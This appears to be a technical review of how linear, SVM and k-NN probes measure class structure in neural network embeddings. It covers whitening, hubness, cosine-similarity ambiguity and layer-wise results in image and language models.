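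Whitening can make classification less accurate, however. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on sentence embeddings from eight models. Whitening lowered average accuracy for every model, for example from 79.5 to 76.3 per cent for BERT and from 81.5 to 66.2 per cent for LLaMA. They reached the same conclusion with SVMs. In principle a linear classifier could undo whitening by adjusting its weights, so the loss must come from fitting the classifier on limited data.

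Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, explain how whitening changes distances. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the leading 95 of 768 directions account for 66 per cent of the average squared distance from the mean. After whitening, which gives every direction equal variance, their share is 95/768, or 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent comes from directions that varied little before whitening, many of which may be noise.

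With few examples, whitening can make every pair of points equally distant, whatever their labels. Any n points span at most n − 1 directions. If the embedding has at least that many coordinates, equalising the variance normally places the points at the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. This may explain part of the LLaMA result. LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and accuracy fell from 90.4 to 60.8 per cent on a collection of 3,777 examples.

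Whitening can be made milder. Yang and colleagues add a small constant to each variance before dividing, so that directions with very little variance are not magnified too much, and most of their improvement over ordinary whitening came from this step. *Relevance-Guided Residual Calibration for Spectral Compression of Dense Retrieval Embeddings* (2026) describes partial whitening, which shrinks the differences in variance without eliminating them. The strength of the correction is then another setting, like k or C, to choose on data outside the test set.

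### Concentration

Distances lose contrast as the number of independent coordinates grows, an effect that Beyer and colleagues analysed for nearest-neighbour search in 1999. Suppose two points u and v each have d independent, bell-shaped coordinates with variance 1. Each coordinate contributes (u_i − v_i)² to the squared distance, an amount with mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance therefore has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). Taking the square root gives a typical distance of

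‖u − v‖ ≈ √(2d) ± 1

The average grows with d but the spread does not, so in relative terms all distances become alike. For a typical query and 1,000 other points, the approximate distances are:

| d | Nearest point | Farthest point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 4.8 | about 80 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 4 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 768 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 1.15 |

In 768 dimensions, a small disturbance to the embeddings can change which point is nearest. Whether this harms a k-NN probe depends on how the classes differ. If the class means differ by one standard deviation in every coordinate, points of the same class are about 39 apart and points of different classes about 48, so a k-NN probe can easily separate the classes. If the means differ by three standard deviations in a single coordinate, the typical distances are 39.2 within a class and 39.3 between classes. A 1-NN probe would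 then be close to chance, while a linear probe with enough examples could approach 93 per cent accuracy.

The standard reply is that real embeddings do not have hundreds of independent coordinates. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the region the data occupy, can be far smaller.

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension uses only nearest-neighbour distances. As Doimo (2022) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, the method takes the ratio m of each point's distance to its second neighbour to its distance to its first. If the points are spread evenly over a small patch of dimension D, the probability that m exceeds a value t is t^(−D), which leads to the estimate

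D ≈ n / Σ ln m_i

Half the ratios of second-nearest to nearest neighbour distance exceed 1.41 in two dimensions, but only 1.035 in 20. Noise inflates the dimension estimate because, very close to a point, the data spread in every direction that the noise does. Doimo's version, Gride, uses more distant neighbours to reduce this effect.

Effective rank, a cruder measure, is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance. On 5,000 photographs, Ahnouch and Elaachak found effective ranks of 95 for CLIP and 205 for DINOv2, each out of 768. The intrinsic dimension may be lower, since a low-dimensional curved surface can extend in many directions. The reply therefore weakens the objection considerably, but with 95 independent directions, the farthest of 1,000 points would still be only about 1.5 times as far away as the nearest.

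A low effective dimension can also be a problem. Parupudi found that GPT-2 effectively uses about two of its 768 dimensions, but only because one coordinate holds 41 per cent of the variance. Whitening spreads the variance equally over all directions, which makes distances more likely to concentrate. Even so, whitened embeddings don't behave like the independent coordinates in the table. In six image networks, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the lengths of whitened embeddings varied about six to eight times as much as those of bell-shaped data with the same covariance.

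### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, some points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović and colleagues studied these hubs in 2010. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses their measure, the k-occurrence N_k(x), which is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, because every point has k neighbours to hand out. The usual summary of hubness is the skewness of N_k, or

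S = average of (N_k(x) − k)³ / σ³

where σ is the standard deviation of N_k. It is zero if the distribution is symmetric and large if a few points have very high counts. *GICDM* (2026) also counts antihubs, the points with N_k = 0. Even the toy data have one: no labelled point has (4, 3) as its nearest neighbour, while (1, 1) and (3, 1) are each the nearest neighbour of two.

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. With d independent coordinates of variance 1, the average squared distance from a fixed point x to the others is d + ‖x − μ‖², where μ is the mean. For d = 768, a typical point has ‖x − μ‖² = 768, and one that is two standard deviations more central has about 690, so its squared distances to the other points are about 78 lower on average. For a given query, squared distances have a standard deviation of only about 68, so this small difference is enough to place the central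 point closer than most others. The same effect exists in two dimensions, but there each point's immediate surroundings matter far more. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that hubness increased steadily with dimension.

In a k-NN probe, hubs vote far more often than other examples. Suppose a bank holds 50,000 examples and k is 20. An average example is a neighbour of 20 others, but a hub might be a neighbour of 2,000. If the hub has the wrong label, or lies near the border of its class, it adds a wrong vote to many of those 2,000 decisions. Antihubs take up space in the bank but almost never vote. Before trusting a k-NN score, a researcher can count how many neighbour lists each example appears in (N_k) and check how much the score changes without the largest hubs.

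*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the corrections into centring and scaling. Centring is meant to remove the advantage of central points. A simple version subtracts the mean embedding and then divides each vector by its length, which puts all the points at the same distance from the origin. This takes little computation but discards any information in the vectors' lengths.

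Scaling adjusts each distance for how crowded the space around its two end points is, for example by dividing it by their typical distances to their own neighbours. A hub is close to many other embeddings, so scaling increases its distances relative to the rest. The method requires a neighbour search for every example in the bank. It also makes the distance between two embeddings depend on which other examples are in the bank, so the result describes the network less directly.

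### When training leaves cosine similarity undetermined

The distances discussed so far are well defined but unhelpful. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that for some models the cosine has no definite value. They studied linear recommender systems, which give each user a vector a and each item a vector b, and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product a · b.

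Multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. Nothing happens to the dot products:

| | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate of items × 3 | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second coordinate of items × 3 | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

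The three versions make identical predictions, yet the items are unrelated in one, similar in another and nearly opposite in the third. In general, any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal can replace the matrices of user and item vectors, A and B, with AD and BD⁻¹, because

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

If the training loss depends only on the product ABᵀ, it stays the same when A is replaced by AD and B by BD⁻¹, where D is any invertible diagonal matrix. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues chose a D that gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

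The result depends on how training penalises large weights. A penalty on the product of the two matrices leaves D arbitrary, whereas separate penalties on each matrix fix the solution up to a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. The cosines are then unique but not necessarily meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the best measure of similarity.

Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. The argument holds exactly for layers with rectifiers, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. An ordinary penalty on squared weights removes this freedom to rescale by balancing the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights, regardless of whether the resulting distances reflect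 similarity.

Bouhsine (2026) replied, in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, that the problem comes from using a measure that training did not use. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, as many contrastive methods do, the embeddings cannot be rescaled by an arbitrary D without breaking that constraint. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles. Steck and colleagues also recommend training with cosine similarity, so the disagreement is mostly about how general the warning should be.

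Euclidean distance can also mislead when a network was trained with a contrastive loss based on cosine similarity. Ahnouch and Elaachak proved that such a loss does not determine the embeddings' lengths. When they multiplied each embedding in a batch by a different random factor, the loss stayed at 35.766749 to every printed digit. Euclidean distances between unnormalised embeddings are therefore partly arbitrary, and cosine is the natural choice for a k-NN probe.

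A researcher probing a frozen network can't change how it was trained, but standardising each coordinate removes the freedom in D, because multiplying a coordinate by 3 also triples its standard deviation. All three versions of a recommender system would then give the same distances between items. Whitening does the same for any invertible linear change to the embeddings, including rotations and mixtures of coordinates. Both corrections make the distances reproducible, but standardising assumes that every coordinate should have equal weight, and whitening assumes this of every direction. The network's own computations may weight them unequally.

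## What the probes find in image networks, layer by layer

In networks trained to classify images, the classes generally become easier to decode in deeper layers. Linear probes, SVMs and k-NN all show this trend, but they differ in how suddenly decoding improves. The trend does not always hold in networks trained without labels, where the choice of probe can also change which of two networks scores higher.

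### Classes become easier to decode with depth

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, compared layers by how few directions a classifier needs. They treated each layer in the same way:

1. Compute a Gaussian kernel between every pair of images, using that layer's embeddings.
2. Find the d leading principal components, the directions in the kernel's space along which the images vary most.
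3. Fit a linear model that predicts the labels from those d components alone.

*Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012) describes the error as what remains of the labels after projecting them onto the components:

e(d) = ‖T − U_d U_dᵀ T‖²

Here T is the table of labels, and the columns of U_d are the images' values on the d components, scaled to length 1. The number d has to be small, because a Gaussian kernel with enough components can fit almost any labels.

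A low error at small d means that the classes differ along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. According to *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (2013), the relevant variation in an unsuitable representation is only in the smallest components. The four points at (±1, 0) and (±1, 100) from earlier are an extreme case. With an ordinary dot product as the kernel, the first component is vertical and doesn't predict the labels at all, but the first two components together predict them perfectly.

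Montavon and colleagues studied fairly shallow networks on 10,000 training images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deeper layers needed fewer components to reach a low error, and the network's structure affected how quickly that number fell from layer to layer. *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, found the best representations in networks that separated the classes only in their last layers.

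Alain and Bengio dropped the kernel and fitted linear probes to much larger networks. Their ResNet-50 has four stages, each made of several blocks, and the embeddings become wider from one stage to the next. The probes predicted the 1,000 ImageNet categories:

| Stage | Numbers per image after pooling | Probe error after the first block | Probe error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
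| 2 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

A wider embedding gives a linear probe more features to use, but width cannot explain the whole trend, because the error also fell within each of the four stages, where width is constant. The error barely changed with the first two doublings of width. It fell from 51 to 41 per cent with the third, and the added width may have contributed to that drop.

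In Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations from its layer, and again the error fell steadily with depth. This comparison is rougher because 1,000 activations are a quarter of the smallest layer but well under 1 per cent of the largest.

Some of this linear separability appears without training. In a small handwritten-digit network with random weights, the probe error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in later layers, and most of the improvement came from the first rectifier.

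The probes can also reveal faults that do not show in the training loss. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) compared three probes on varying numbers of principal components from a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After each of the network's eight blocks, they standardised the activations, kept the first d ordinary principal components, and fitted k-NN with k = 10, a nearest-class-mean probe and a linear SVM.

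Up to the fourth block, the k-NN probe improved as d grew to about 100 components and then became significantly worse. Nearest class mean levelled off at about the same point, while the SVM kept improving until it had all the components. The low-variance directions therefore held information about the classes. The SVM could give them suitable weights, whereas for k-NN they added more noise than signal.

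From the fifth block onwards, all three probes matched the network's own accuracy with at most ten components. From the sixth, two or three components were enough for 90 per cent of that accuracy. Harley and colleagues infer that neural collapse sets in between the fourth and fifth blocks. The variance figures are consistent with this. If ten classes collapse to equally spaced points, their means vary equally along nine directions, so two or three directions account for 22 or 33 per cent of the variance. The measured share was between 20 and 40 per cent. However, equal scores from three probes are only indirect evidence of collapse, and the study covers a single network.

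### How closely simple classifiers match the network

A probe can be as accurate as the network and still make different mistakes, so Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared individual predictions. They trained three networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: Wide-ResNet 28-10, a deep convolutional network with unusually wide layers; LeNet, a small early convolutional network; and a perceptron with one hidden layer of 640 units. At intervals during training, they fitted k-NN (k = 30), an SVM and logistic regression to the embeddings just before the output layer.

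Their first measure is the probability that a fitted classifier M and the network give an input s the same label:

P_SAME(M) = p(f_M(s) = f_DNN(s))

Their second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities behind the labels:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the fitted classifier's probability for class i and q_i is the network's. The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Cohen and colleagues averaged it over all the images. It can detect differences that P_SAME misses. Suppose 27 of an image's 30 neighbours are cats and three are dogs, so that k-NN gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the network gives 0.99 and 0.01. Both classify the image as a cat, but the divergence is 0.14.

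All three classifiers reached about the same test accuracy as the network. Agreement on individual images rose during training and was higher in deeper networks. For k-NN on Wide-ResNet embeddings, agreement approached 100 per cent on all three data sets.

### Whether the network searches for neighbours

Cohen and colleagues concluded that the network memorises its training data in a new space and bases its predictions on a k-NN search in that space. Matching outputs from the network and a k-NN classifier are not enough to establish this.

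High accuracy alone guarantees much of the agreement. If two classifiers are right on shares a and b of the images, they agree on at least a + b − 1 of them. Two classifiers that are each 99 per cent accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST agree on at least 98 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy, the guaranteed agreement is only 60 per cent, so near-total agreement is much more informative on a hard task such as CIFAR-100 than on MNIST.

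The SVM and logistic regression also matched the network closely, as expected with a linear output layer. When classes form tight clusters, k-NN and nearest class mean also give the same answers, so agreement does not show which of these procedures, if any, the network uses.

The procedures do differ when someone deletes a training image. Deleting it from a k-NN bank can change a prediction immediately, but a trained network keeps no bank, so its predictions stay the same unless someone retrains it. The results support the narrower claim that when a network generalises well, a vote among neighbours in its last embedding predicts its output very well.

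Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, argued that networks and k-NN are qualitatively different. A given data set and k determine a single k-NN classifier, so they asked whether networks trained on the same data also compute the same function. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, two of which differed only in their random starting weights, and then repeated the training with random labels. All of the networks classified their training images perfectly.

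To compare two networks, Gu and Tresp used an image generator to find pictures that strongly activated each class in the first network. They then measured the divergence between the two networks' outputs on those pictures. Networks trained on true labels gave almost the same outputs, while those trained on random labels differed widely, even when only their starting weights were different.

This is good evidence that networks do not act like k-NN on raw pixels. It is weaker evidence against the claim by Cohen and colleagues, which concerns neighbours in each network's own embedding space. Two networks with different embeddings give an image different neighbours, so k-NN classifiers fitted to those embeddings could disagree as well, but Gu and Tresp did not fit any. Their networks also differed most when trained on random labels, the condition in which Cohen and colleagues found that k-NN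 stops matching the network on new images.

### Where memorised labels become decodable

Random labels let researchers study memorisation separately, because a network can learn them only by memorising the label of each image. When Cohen and colleagues fitted their classifiers to every layer of a Wide-ResNet trained on true labels, accuracy improved gradually with depth. In networks trained on random labels, the classifiers could recover the memorised labels only from the last layers.

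The divergence between k-NN and the network also changed during training. With true labels, it followed the same trend on training and test images. With random labels, the training and test curves stayed together until the network first classified all its training images correctly. After that, the divergence fell towards zero on the training images and rose to a constant level on the test images. The SVM and logistic regression showed this split less clearly and less consistently.

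Cohen and colleagues then made networks overfit real labels by training them on only part of the data, without weight decay or altered copies of the images. The k-NN curves separated again, at about the point of perfect training accuracy for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and at 90 per cent training accuracy for CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest using the separation as a sign of overfitting. This needs no labels for the test images, but the rise on real test data was slight, so it may be hard to spot in practice.

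Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, measured class separation without fitting any classifier. They pooled the embeddings of two classes and joined all the points with a minimal spanning tree, the set of lines with the smallest total length that connects every point. If S of the lines join points of different classes, and the classes have n and m points, the separation is

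H = 1 − S(n + m) / (2nm)

H is near 0 for thoroughly mixed classes and near 1 for well-separated ones. In the toy data set, the tree has five lines, and only the one from (1, 1) to (3, 1) joins points from different classes. H is therefore 1 − 6/18, or 0.67.

Waagen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network five times on CIFAR-10 with random labels. In four of the five runs, training did not significantly increase the average separation in any convolutional layer. Separation rose by about 0.24 in the last hidden layer, which has 512 activations, and by about 1 in the output scores. With true labels, separation already improved in the third and fourth convolutional layers. These results support the finding that memorised labels appear in later layers, and the separation measure does not depend on fitting a boundary.

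The last step also shows that a neighbourhood measure and a linear probe can give very different results. The output scores are a linear function of the 512 activations, so if the scores separate the classes almost perfectly, a linear probe could separate the same training images one layer earlier, where H was only about 0.24. A flat surface already divided the classes there, but many points still had their nearest neighbours on the other side.

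*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses k-NN probes with k = 30 to study individual images. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the probes' predictions all match the network's final prediction. For example, if the probes at layers 0 to 5 predict cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, and the network predicts dog, the prediction depth is 3.

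Images with a low prediction depth tended to be typical examples of their class. Networks learned them earlier in training and were more likely to classify them correctly. Mislabelled images had a high prediction depth. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels, probes in earlier layers tended to give the mislabelled images their original, correct class, and only probes in later layers predicted the assigned label. During training, the network also tended to predict the correct class first and the assigned label later.

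For some images, the middle layers were more accurate than the output. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 images whose predictions settled in an early layer when the images were in the training set but in a late layer when they were not, such as birds that resembled another class. The full network classified 25 per cent of them correctly, compared with 98 per cent for a k-NN probe on layer 4. They chose these images as an extreme case, so the result does not mean that layer 4 is better overall. More recently, *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used prediction depth in a visual tool for finding difficult images.

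Researchers concluded from results like these that early layers generalise and later layers memorise. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this by training networks on data with 10 per cent random labels, then resetting the weights of one layer at a time to their values from earlier in training. Resetting the final layers had little effect on accuracy for the mislabelled images.

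In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels almost 100 per cent of the time. Because the layer was retrained without those labels, the information about them had to come from other layers. They also found that memorisation often depended on about five neurons or channels, scattered across the network.

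Both sets of results can be true, because a probe locates where a label becomes decodable, while resetting weights tests which layers the prediction depends on. An early layer might move a mislabelled image only slightly towards its assigned class, too little to change its neighbours, and later layers could then amplify the shift. The k-NN probes would then detect the label late even though the memorisation began much earlier. The two lines of work also used different amounts of label noise, since Cohen and colleagues randomised all the labels.

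### Gradual and sudden change

Doimo studied how neighbourhoods change in ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The method estimates how densely the embeddings are packed around each point:

ρ = k / (N V)

N is the number of points and V is the volume of the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour, calculated with the data's intrinsic dimension instead of the number of coordinates. Peaks in this density are the cluster centres. Labels are needed only to check what each cluster contains.

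The early layers removed structure that was irrelevant to the classes, and by layer 34 there was a single peak. By layer 97 there were two, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes emerged only around layer 140. Images changed neighbours mostly in a few layers near the output.

Alain and Bengio's linear probes, by contrast, improved at almost every block. Differences between the networks could explain part of this, but the two methods would probably give different results even on the same network. A linear probe can improve whenever the classes move slightly further apart along some direction, while an image's neighbours change only when the differences between classes become large compared with all the other differences between images. A steady process can therefore produce gradual improvement in a linear probe and a sudden change in a neighbourhood measure.

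The pattern also depends on the network's design and training task. In a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them with attention, Doimo found that the peaks developed more gradually and were already present in the middle layers. Image GPT, a transformer trained without labels to generate images, never formed peaks that matched the ImageNet classes. In its middle layers, though, images of the same class were still neighbours on a smaller scale.

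*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern from earlier work, in which the features of networks that learn to predict hidden pixels can become more abstract up to some layer and then less so. This makes sense because the last layers have to produce pixels rather than classes. The steady rise towards the output is mainly a finding about classifiers.

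### Scoring encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels, so they have no classification accuracy of their own. Researchers usually freeze the encoder and report how well a linear probe, k-NN or both can predict ImageNet categories from its embeddings. They now use these scores to rank training methods.

The two probes can rank the same encoders differently. *LocaLeJEPA* (Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, 2026) tested several encoders with a linear probe and with similarity-weighted k-NN at k = 20. The LeJEPA training method gives different crops of an image similar embeddings while spreading all the embeddings evenly in all directions. The paper's own method, LocaLeJEPA, instead spreads the embeddings evenly within one or more groups. ViT-S/8 and ViT-L/14 are a small and a large vision transformer. The ResNet-50 is a variant in which rotating or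 reflecting an image changes the features predictably.

| Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Linear probe (1 and 2) | k-NN (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/8, LeJEPA | ResNet-50, LeJEPA | **44.6%**, 43.4% | 32.8%, **34.5%** |
| ViT-S/8, LeJEPA with new settings | ResNet-50, LeJEPA with new settings | **51.6%**, 48.8% | 38.9%, **39.7%** |
| ViT-S/8, LocaLeJEPA with one group | ResNet-50, LocaLeJEPA with four groups | **59.7%**, 55.2% | 45.4%, **47.5%** |
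| ViT-S/8, LocaLeJEPA with one group | ViT-L/14, LeJEPA | **59.7%**, 54.7% | 45.4%, **46.0%** |

In every row, the first encoder scores higher with the linear probe and the second scores higher with k-NN. The ViT-S/8 scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.33 points. The other encoders had only one run each, so the smallest k-NN differences may not be reliable. All four reversals are between encoders with different network designs. Within ViT-S/8, the training methods ranked in the same order with both probes.

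Such reversals occur mainly because encoders differ in how much their outputs vary in ways unrelated to the classes. A linear probe can ignore this variation, but k-NN cannot. The LeJEPA and LocaLeJEPA losses also do not act directly on the distances that the probes use. The probes use the encoder's own output, while both losses apply to the output of a projector, an extra network attached to the encoder during training.

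The gap between the probes is especially large for masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. Reconstruction requires details such as colour and texture, which affect the distances between embeddings even when they are irrelevant to the class. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' masked network, for example, scored almost twice as high with a linear probe as with k-NN.

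*Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* reports an even wider gap between the two probes for two masked autoencoders. The one trained on cuneiform signs scored 43.7 per cent with a linear probe and 16.3 per cent with k-NN at k = 10. The one trained on ordinary photographs scored 25.2 and 7.8 per cent. The cuneiform-trained network therefore scored higher with both probes.

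Some of that gap may come from preprocessing. The linear probe standardised each coordinate, while k-NN used cosine similarity on embeddings that were only divided by their length. A few coordinates with large values could therefore have dominated the choice of neighbours without affecting the linear probe in the same way.

k-NN can also completely miss information that a linear probe picks up. In one test, the labelled signs came from Old Babylonian tablets and the test signs from later Neo-Assyrian ones. With the encoder trained on photographs, k-NN scored 3.3 per cent, below the 4.7 per cent from always guessing the most common Old Babylonian sign. A linear probe on the same encoder scored 9.1 per cent.

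More flexible probes can change the ranking again. Lowe and colleagues compared a linear probe with an attentive probe, which learns how to combine the embeddings of an image's patches. Among small vision transformers, I-JEPA, which learns to predict the embeddings of hidden patches, scored 52.4 per cent with the linear probe, compared with 49.8 per cent for a masked autoencoder. With the attentive probe, the masked autoencoder scored higher, at 66.4 per cent compared with 61.9 per cent for I-JEPA. Much of the masked autoencoder's class information was evidently spread across the patches in a form that the linear probe could not use.

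## What the probes find in language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so a text of 500 tokens in a 32-layer model has 16,000 candidate embeddings before any averaging. Probe results therefore depend on which layer and tokens are used and how their vectors are pooled.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) show that the layer that best matches a model's word associations depends on how the embeddings are extracted. They embedded 5,000 English nouns with eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the similarities between embeddings with each model's own answers in word-association tests. The best match was about 30 per cent of the way through the network when a noun's vector came from a short prompt, such as a question about the word's meaning, and about 72 per cent of the way through when they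 averaged the noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences. A claim that a model encodes word meaning at a certain depth should therefore state the extraction method.

Some researchers combine probes from many layers instead of choosing one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* fits a separate linear classifier to each of 31 to 59 layers, then combines their scores with logistic regression. It fits the regression only to scores on texts that the classifiers were not trained on, because otherwise a layer whose classifier had memorised its training texts would get too much weight. For conversations, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compares probes on the current token with probes on running averages over the current reply or the whole conversation.

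### Regions with a single label

Early work on text embeddings included an attempt to measure their arrangement without choosing a classifier at all. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, were concerned that probe scores depend too much on the probe. In one task, labelling the meanings of prepositions, retraining the same classifier could change its accuracy by about 8 points. Their method divides the labelled embeddings into regions that each contain a single label:

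1. Treat every embedding as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their means.
3. Merge them, unless the convex hull of the result (the smallest convex shape containing all its points) would overlap a cluster with another label.
4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

Two convex hulls are disjoint exactly when a flat surface separates them, and a standard linear program can check whether one exists. On the six labelled toy points, the method ends with two triangles, one per class.

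If the number of regions equals the number of labels, a flat surface separates every pair of labels in the training data. Zhou and Srikumar tested this on part-of-speech tagging with 17 labels. Four of the five models they compared had 17 regions, and a linear SVM fitted the training data perfectly for each. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, had 1,487 regions.

A linear SVM still classified 99.97 per cent of RoBERTa-large's training examples correctly. A few stray points can break up many regions. In the toy data, adding a point at (3.5, 1) with label A increases the number of regions from two to four, because it blocks the B points from merging and cannot join the other A points. The number of regions shows whether perfect linear separation is possible, but it is a poor measure of how close the data come to it. It is also informative only with plenty of data, since a flat surface can separate any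 769 points in general position in a 768-dimensional space, whatever their labels.

The spacing of the regions is more informative. The distance between two regions equals the margin of the SVM that separates them, and Zhou and Srikumar recorded the smallest such distance between regions with different labels. Across the 12 layers of BERT-base, this distance first rose and then fell, as did the accuracy of the best classifier they could find. Both also increased when they fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained its weights further on the task:

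| Task | Smallest distance, before and after | Best accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778, 4.231 | 77.5%, 81.6% |
| Preposition function | 0.333, 2.686 | 86.1%, 88.4% |
| Part of speech | 0.301, 0.770 | 93.6%, 96.0% |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.421, 4.734 | 86.9%, 90.0% |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.345, 1.075 | 91.5%, 94.8% |

The distances do not predict accuracy across tasks. Before fine-tuning, preposition role had the largest distance and the lowest accuracy. Scaling up all the embeddings would also increase the distances without making classification easier.

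The distances between labels also indicated which ones the best classifier would confuse. Zhou and Srikumar grouped pairs of labels by small, medium or large distance, and at least 93 per cent of the errors in every task fell in the small-distance group. This is unsurprising for grammatical dependencies, because that group contained 928 of the 1,081 pairs. The result is stronger for relations between nouns, where the group contained 20 of the 45 pairs and accounted for 93.2 per cent of the errors.

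The regions can also serve as a classifier that gives a new point the label of the nearest region. This was more accurate than 1-NN in every comparison. A region includes the space between its examples, which 1-NN ignores. Suppose class A has examples at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and class B has one at (5, 2). A query at (5, 0.5) is 0.5 from the segment joining the A points, so the region classifier labels it A, but 1-NN labels it B because the B point is the nearest example.

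### What classifiers use besides distance

Zhou and Srikumar (2023), in *METAPROBE*, used these regions to study how classifiers reach their decisions. They trained 1,010 classifiers, from linear models to small neural networks, on each combination of data set and embedding. They could then count how many classifiers chose each label at any point in the space. If 900 chose A and the rest chose B, the target for that point was about 89 per cent A and 11 per cent B.

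They then fitted a linear model to predict these shares from geometry alone, using 20,000 points sampled between pairs of training examples. Some of the features described a region by itself, such as its size, and others measured the distance from the point to the region. A third group measured how much the arrangement would change if the point joined the region. One of these compares the SVM boundary between two regions before and after the addition:

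change = ‖W_before − W_after‖₁ / (‖W_before‖₁ + ‖W_after‖₁)

where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the boundary's weights. In the toy data, adding the unlabelled point q = (1, 3) to class A leaves the boundary at x = 2, so the change is 0. Adding it to class B tilts the boundary to x + y = 3. The weights go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the change is 1/3. This favours A, in agreement with the distances.

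The fitted model relied on both distances and changes to the boundary, and the patterns also held for tasks and embeddings outside its training data. A nearest-neighbour probe uses only distances, so it leaves out part of what predicts these classifiers' behaviour. But the finding concerns classifiers trained on embeddings, not the language model's own computation.

### Nearest neighbours in text encoders

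A text encoder such as BERT reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) uses k-NN, alongside a linear probe, as a routine check on frozen encoders. The researchers averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens and tested both probes on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. For k-NN, they tried k = 1, 3, 10 and 30 with both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and reported the best result. All the probing of a 250-million-parameter model took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

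Larger BERT models had less usable frozen embeddings, even though they were better at filling in words. The two largest in the main series, both with more than 500 million parameters, scored below the smallest. Dervishi and colleagues attribute this to the last layers specialising in word reconstruction. Linear probes on earlier layers support their explanation. In a 239-million-parameter BERT, the average score was 67.4 at the last layer and 70.2 three layers earlier.

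Their alternative, CrossBERT, uses a small separate network for reconstruction. A 279-million-parameter version scored 73.8 with a linear probe, compared with 67.4 for BERT, although the two were almost equal after full fine-tuning. Unstable training may explain some of BERT's decline with size. A BERT with 2 billion parameters, trained with adjusted settings, scored 72.2.

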